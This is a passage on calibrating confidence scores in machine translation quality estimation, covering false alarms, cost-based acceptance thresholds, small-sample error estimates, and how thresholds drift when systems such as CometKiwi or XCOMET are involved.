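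If only 5% of the words in a text were wrong and the detection rates stayed the same, about 2.5% of the unflagged words would be wrong, but only one flag in seven would mark a real error. The editors' experience in QE4PE suggests that people soon lose patience with so many false alarms.

This decision more often applies to whole sentences. Chelba and colleagues found that ordinary speakers and professionals judge translations very differently, so a threshold that is safe for one group of users may not be safe for another.

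Calibration matters most when a program uses confidence scores to decide which translations to let through unchecked. Suppose checking a sentence takes one minute and fixing a missed error later takes 20. Checking saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 1 in 20, so the program should let through only translations with a confidence above 0.95. If its scores are too high, it will let through too many errors. A company that always checks a fixed share of its sentences needs the scores only to rank them.

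A company without calibrated scores can still use its own graded translations to choose a confidence threshold, as Ueffing and Ney did with development data and Quirk did with 50 sentences. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the risk. If people check 100 accepted translations and find errors in five, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%.

A threshold can also become too lenient when the translation system changes. If a developer starts using CometKiwi to choose among candidates, CometKiwi scores will rise by more than the quality does, and the old threshold will let through more bad translations. Human editing can cause the opposite problem, where a rule based on XCOMET could keep sending corrected texts back for another check. In QE4PE, XCOMET scores for biomedical texts did not improve after editing, although human annotators saw large gains.
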